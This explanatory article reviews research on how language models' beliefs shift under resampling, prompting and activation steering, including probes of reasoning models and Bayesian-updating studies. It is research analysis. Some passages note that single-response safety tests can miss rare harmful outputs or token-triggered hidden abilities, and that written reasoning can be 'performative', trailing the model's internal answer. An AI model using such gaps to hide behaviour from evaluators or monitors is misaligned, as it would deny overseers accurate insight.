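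With hundreds of samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere but still changed sharply at a few forks. Differences between repeated estimates shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise does, so much of the fluctuation in smaller samples was noise. This revises the 2024 account of "chaotic" uncertainty in GPT-3.5, but the team didn't repeat the GPT-3.5 experiments, so nobody knows how many of the original change points would remain.

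The researchers used this regularity to reduce the number of completions they needed. Their program looks for forks and splits the answer into segments at those points. It then smooths the results within each segment by pooling those from neighbouring positions, giving closer ones more weight. When the researchers sampled Llama at every fourth token, smoothing 30 completions gave the same accuracy as about 3.3 times as many unsmoothed ones. When they sampled at every token, the figure was 7.3 times. With 100 completions, the figures fell to 1.0 (no gain) and 1.6 times.

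The method is weakest at the largest forks. Bigelow and colleagues measured a fork's size by how much probability moves between answers from one position to the next. Smoothing helped near forks of at least 0.10, made little difference at 0.15, and was slightly worse than the raw data at 0.20, where only 21 questions were available. Sampling less often can also miss a fork. With 30 completions, the error near forks rose from 0.067 when sampling every four tokens to 0.159 when sampling every 16 tokens. The paper claims roughly fourfold savings without losing accuracy in identifying forks, but these results make that doubtful for the largest forks. Goodfire's AI agent Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

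### Beliefs and written reasoning

Resampling estimates what a model would eventually answer, but the model may settle on that answer internally long before it appears in the text. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues, including Bigelow, studied this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained probes, small networks that read a model's activations, to predict its final answer at each stage of its reasoning. They also interrupted the models and made them answer, and asked another language model whether the reasoning so far indicated an answer. On MMLU, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, well before the text indicated it. The paper calls such reasoning "performative". On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions for DeepSeek-R1 improved at nearly the same rate as those of the language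 model reading the text. The average difference between the two rates was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU. Reconsiderations and sudden realisations in the text occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes also detected large shifts in belief, though the evidence on whether the two coincided in time was inconsistent. Stopping the models once a probe was confident reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

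### What tests of single responses can miss

Bigelow and colleagues drew a warning for safety testing from both the coin-flip and forking studies. In 2023, they argued that if one more example can suddenly bring out a new ability, a model's behaviour may also change dramatically within a single conversation. In 2024, they extended the argument to the model's own output. A test that records one response to each question captures only one of the model's possible responses, and users may get others by accident or by deliberately steering the model. Bigelow and colleagues were particularly concerned about abilities that stay hidden until a specific token triggers them.

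The seven tasks in the forking study didn't test harmful behaviour, so its direct evidence is about ordinary answers and stories. But the argument about sampling also applies to rare harmful responses. If 2% of a model's replies to a prompt are harmful, a test that samples one reply will miss the behaviour 98% of the time. With 100 independent replies, the chance of missing it falls to 13%. However, repeating the same prompt can't uncover a change that only happens after a different message from the user.

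## Do prompting and activation steering change the same beliefs?

The coin-flip and forking experiments changed a model's behaviour only through text. Researchers with a copy of a model can also steer it by adding numbers to its activations as it runs. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first posted in November 2025 and accepted for ICML 2026, Bigelow and colleagues argue that both methods change the model's belief in a concept, with examples in the text acting as evidence and steering changing the prior. Bigelow and Daniel Wurgaft are equal first authors.

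### How to make a steering vector

The researchers ran a model on two sets of yes-or-no questions, each followed by an answer. In one set the answers fitted a certain personality, and in the other they didn't. They recorded one layer's activations at the final token, averaged them within each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector. If the layer had three activations instead of 4,096, with averages of (2, 5, 1) and (1, 5, 3), the steering vector would be (1, 0, −2). Features that both sets share, such as the topics of the questions, should mostly cancel out.

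To steer the model, they multiply the vector by a chosen strength, m, and add the result to the same layer's activations. With m = 0.5, activations of (4, 4, 4) become (4.5, 4, 3). A negative m pushes the model away from the personality. In each model, steering worked best at one layer, such as layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### The belief dynamics equation

Let c be the personality and c′ its absence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of an answer that fits the personality equals the model's belief in c. If L is the natural log of the odds of c against c′, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). As before, L is the sum of the prior log odds and the evidence.

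Earlier studies had found that later examples affect language models less than early ones. So although examples that all fit the personality should count equally against c′, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α). The total evidence from N examples is then roughly γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant. With α = 0.5, a model needs four times as many examples, rather than twice as many, to get twice as much evidence.

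For steering, they assume that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the directions of other concepts. They also assume that a weighted sum of the activations gives the log odds of c, with weights that point along c's direction. Adding m copies of the steering vector then raises the log odds by a fixed amount times m, whatever the text. Because this shift doesn't depend on the text, they treat it as a change in the prior. The complete equation is

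log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- a is the change in log odds for each unit of steering.
- m is the steering strength.
- b is the prior log odds, with no examples or steering.
- γ sets the weight of the evidence.
- N is the number of examples.
- α sets how quickly further examples lose weight.

The paper prints one intermediate step with the opposite signs, which would make supporting examples lower the probability.

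The two beliefs are equally probable when the log odds are zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover without steering comes at 4² = 16 examples. Steering towards the personality with m = 1 lowers this to 3² = 9, and steering away with m = −1 raises it to 5² = 25. The table shows the probability of an answer that fits the personality.

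| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The same amount of steering changes the probability by 23 percentage points with 16 examples but by only about one point with 64. A small change in either the text or the steering can therefore have a large effect near the crossover.

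### How well the equation fits

The main tests used five sets of 1,000 questions from a collection published by Perez and colleagues in 2022. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. Three sets concern psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two concern forms of nihilism. Models normally give these traits a low probability. The researchers gave the models between 0 and 128 example questions with answers that matched the trait, and averaged the results over 100 random sequences at each setting. For each trait and language model, they fitted the equation's four parameters to 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths.

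They then left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, refitted the equation and predicted the missing results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The corresponding figures were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for probabilities was also 0.98, though the model adopted the traits after only a few examples. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that models accept more readily, such as an interest in science. In a different task, where the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

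These tests were fairly easy to pass. Most of the steering strengths that the researchers left out of the fit lay between ones they had included. They never tested whether a fit to short contexts could predict the results for long ones, which is the forecast a developer would most need before release. Many of the averages were also close to 100%, where most S-shaped curves would fit, and the paper doesn't compare its equation with any other.

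Fitting averages also doesn't show whether belief changes gradually or suddenly in any one context. Bigelow and colleagues had pointed out this problem in the coin-flip study. They compare the result to findings that groups of people can be rational when individuals are not.

The equation also fails when steering is too strong, and answers drift towards 50% even after many examples. This is possibly because beliefs don't lie along straight lines. A LessWrong post, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, reproduces work by Sarfati and colleagues in which a small Llama model's beliefs about a series of numbers traced curved paths through its activations. A long straight step could leave such a path. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one method of making steering vectors and treated every concept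 as a choice between two options.

### A changed prior or a response bias?

The equation is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, with steering strength and the number of examples raised to a power as its inputs. The Bayesian interpretation names the terms but doesn't change the fit. In the invented example, steering by m = 1 has the same effect as going from 9 examples to 16, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether steering changed the prior or added evidence.

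The shift could also be a response bias. A doctor whose hospital asks for more referrals may refer more patients without believing that more of them are ill. The design rules out a simple bias towards "yes", because half of the answers that fit the trait were "no". But steering could still make the model choose fitting answers more often without changing its other behaviour. Researchers could test this by steering the model towards a trait and checking whether the stories or advice it writes change as the new belief would predict.

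There is also evidence that the shift varies. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a steering vector can work on some inputs but fail, or have the opposite effect, on others. Averaging over many questions would hide these differences. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token.

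In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, changing one token's activations can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. The proof covers a single layer and holds the other activations fixed. The match generally became less accurate with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering can match prompting across a whole model. They also found that steering only a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes just that token, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer. This makes steering look more like prompting, but it doesn't show that either one changes a prior.

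### Do language models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires?

The most direct objection to the Bayesian account predates the steering paper. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the martingale property, which the Bayesian account requires. Suppose a model reads 50 flips of a coin, gives heads a probability of 0.7, and then generates 100 more flips itself. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so over many repetitions, the model's average probability of heads on the next flip should still be 0.7. If the average drifts, the model is treating the flips it generated as evidence about the coin.

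Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With coin flips, most passed when the invented sequence was half as long as the real one, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the invented sequence was twice as long as the real one. Most models failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, even over short sequences, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with simple made-up medical records. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their data were small and artificial, and the test applies only where the order of the observations doesn't matter, so it provides little evidence about stories or conversations.

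Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept these violations but ask how much they harm predictions. They gave two Qwen models 256 random symbols of two kinds and compared their next prediction with the exact Bayesian one. The models' predictions were worse by 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. With few examples, the models were much closer to Bayesian predictions than to raw frequencies, which give a symbol zero probability until it appears. But they were about as close to a rule that adds one to each count before calculating the frequencies. That rule is Bayesian with a particular prior, so the result supports the view that the models' predictions are close to Bayesian, but it doesn't show that a model stores a prior and a posterior, and Chlon and colleagues don't claim that it does.

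The belief dynamics equation gives later examples less weight than earlier ones, whereas an exact Bayesian learner would weight independent examples equally. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that models discounted older evidence instead. The models started with a bias towards heads, then moved towards the true rate as they saw more flips. When the coin changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, their behaviour was best described by a Bayesian learner that gradually forgets both old flips and its prior. If everything keeps 95% of its weight at every step, the prior has less than 1% of its original weight after 100 flips. In the belief dynamics equation, the prior keeps its full weight, though growing evidence eventually outweighs it if α is below 1. Bigelow and colleagues didn't compare the two rules on the persona questions.

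Newer models don't all err in the same direction. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips in a conversation to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. Small models often updated too little, while large ones often became too confident. The same flips also led to different results when shown one at a time rather than all at once, especially in small models. In another task, models had to infer a user's taste from film ratings and then predict a further rating. Larger models were better at identifying the taste but didn't reliably use it in their predictions. This is a problem for Bigelow and colleagues' assumption that the probability of an answer directly measures belief in the concept behind it.

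Updates can also depend on whether news is good or bad. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3 choose between imaginary slot machines. They estimated its learning rate, the fraction of the gap between expected and actual payout that it closed after each result. The rate was 0.87 when the payout was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. At those rates, a model expecting 25 cents would raise its estimate to about 47 cents after winning 50, but lower it only to 22.5 after winning nothing. The pattern reversed for machines it hadn't chosen, and disappeared when someone else made the choice.

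This asymmetry may be rational. Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained specifically for these tasks, a method known to produce nearly optimal Bayesian strategies. The persona tests, however, used only examples that supported the trait, so they couldn't show whether a contrary example reduces belief as much as a supporting one increases it.

### Following beliefs through a story

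In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow and colleagues tracked how Llama-3.1-8B's beliefs changed as it read short computer-generated stories, which contain conflicting evidence. They drew on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which similar concepts occupy nearby regions of a space with a few dimensions. They added uncertainty by treating a belief state as a probability distribution over that space. Reading a story moves the model along a path through the space of possible belief states, which they call a conceptual belief space.

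After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 for six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and divided by 10. If the model gave 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score would be 0.7. They did the same for six genres and for an arbitrary control set of six concepts, including animals and magic. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds some trapped creatures and frees them. The happiness score dropped when he fell, and the sadness score rose when he found the creatures. Both changes reversed after he freed them.

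These scores aren't quite beliefs in the earlier sense, because a sadness rating of 7 could mean either that the model is certain the story is fairly sad or that it is unsure whether the story is very sad. The paper also doesn't fit a Bayesian equation to the scores, because the strength of the evidence varies so much from sentence to sentence.

The researchers trained linear probes, which take a weighted sum of activations, to predict the scores. They used activations from a run in which the model read only the story, without any question about emotions or genres. On new stories, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the control set, on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations therefore contained information about the scores even when the model had not been asked for them.

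Next, they made two maps for each set of concepts, one from the ratings and one from the activations, and compared the distances between concepts. The correlation between the maps was 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the control set. But six concepts have only 15 distances between them, and these aren't independent, since moving one concept changes five of them. Even if they were independent, a gap as large as that between 0.92 and 0.71 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The control correlation may be high because animals often talk in the stories and so appear alongside magic. The emotion map also had a correlation of 0.93 with people's ratings of emotion words in a 1977 study.

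Steering separated the control set more clearly. Steering towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness. The effect spilled over more to concepts closer on the ratings map, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres, while the control map didn't predict the spillover. A Bayesian reader would expect some of this, because sad stories are often angry too. The spillover could also mean that the sadness vector contains some anger, contrary to the steering paper's assumption that different concepts have nearly separate directions.

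The probes were a further problem for that paper's derivation, which requires the direction for reading a belief to also be the direction for changing it. When the researchers added a probe's weights to the activations in one layer, later layers undid the effect, so they had to steer about seven layers at once. Vectors made from the difference between two averages worked in a single layer and affected other concepts less, but their maximum effect on the intended concept was smaller.
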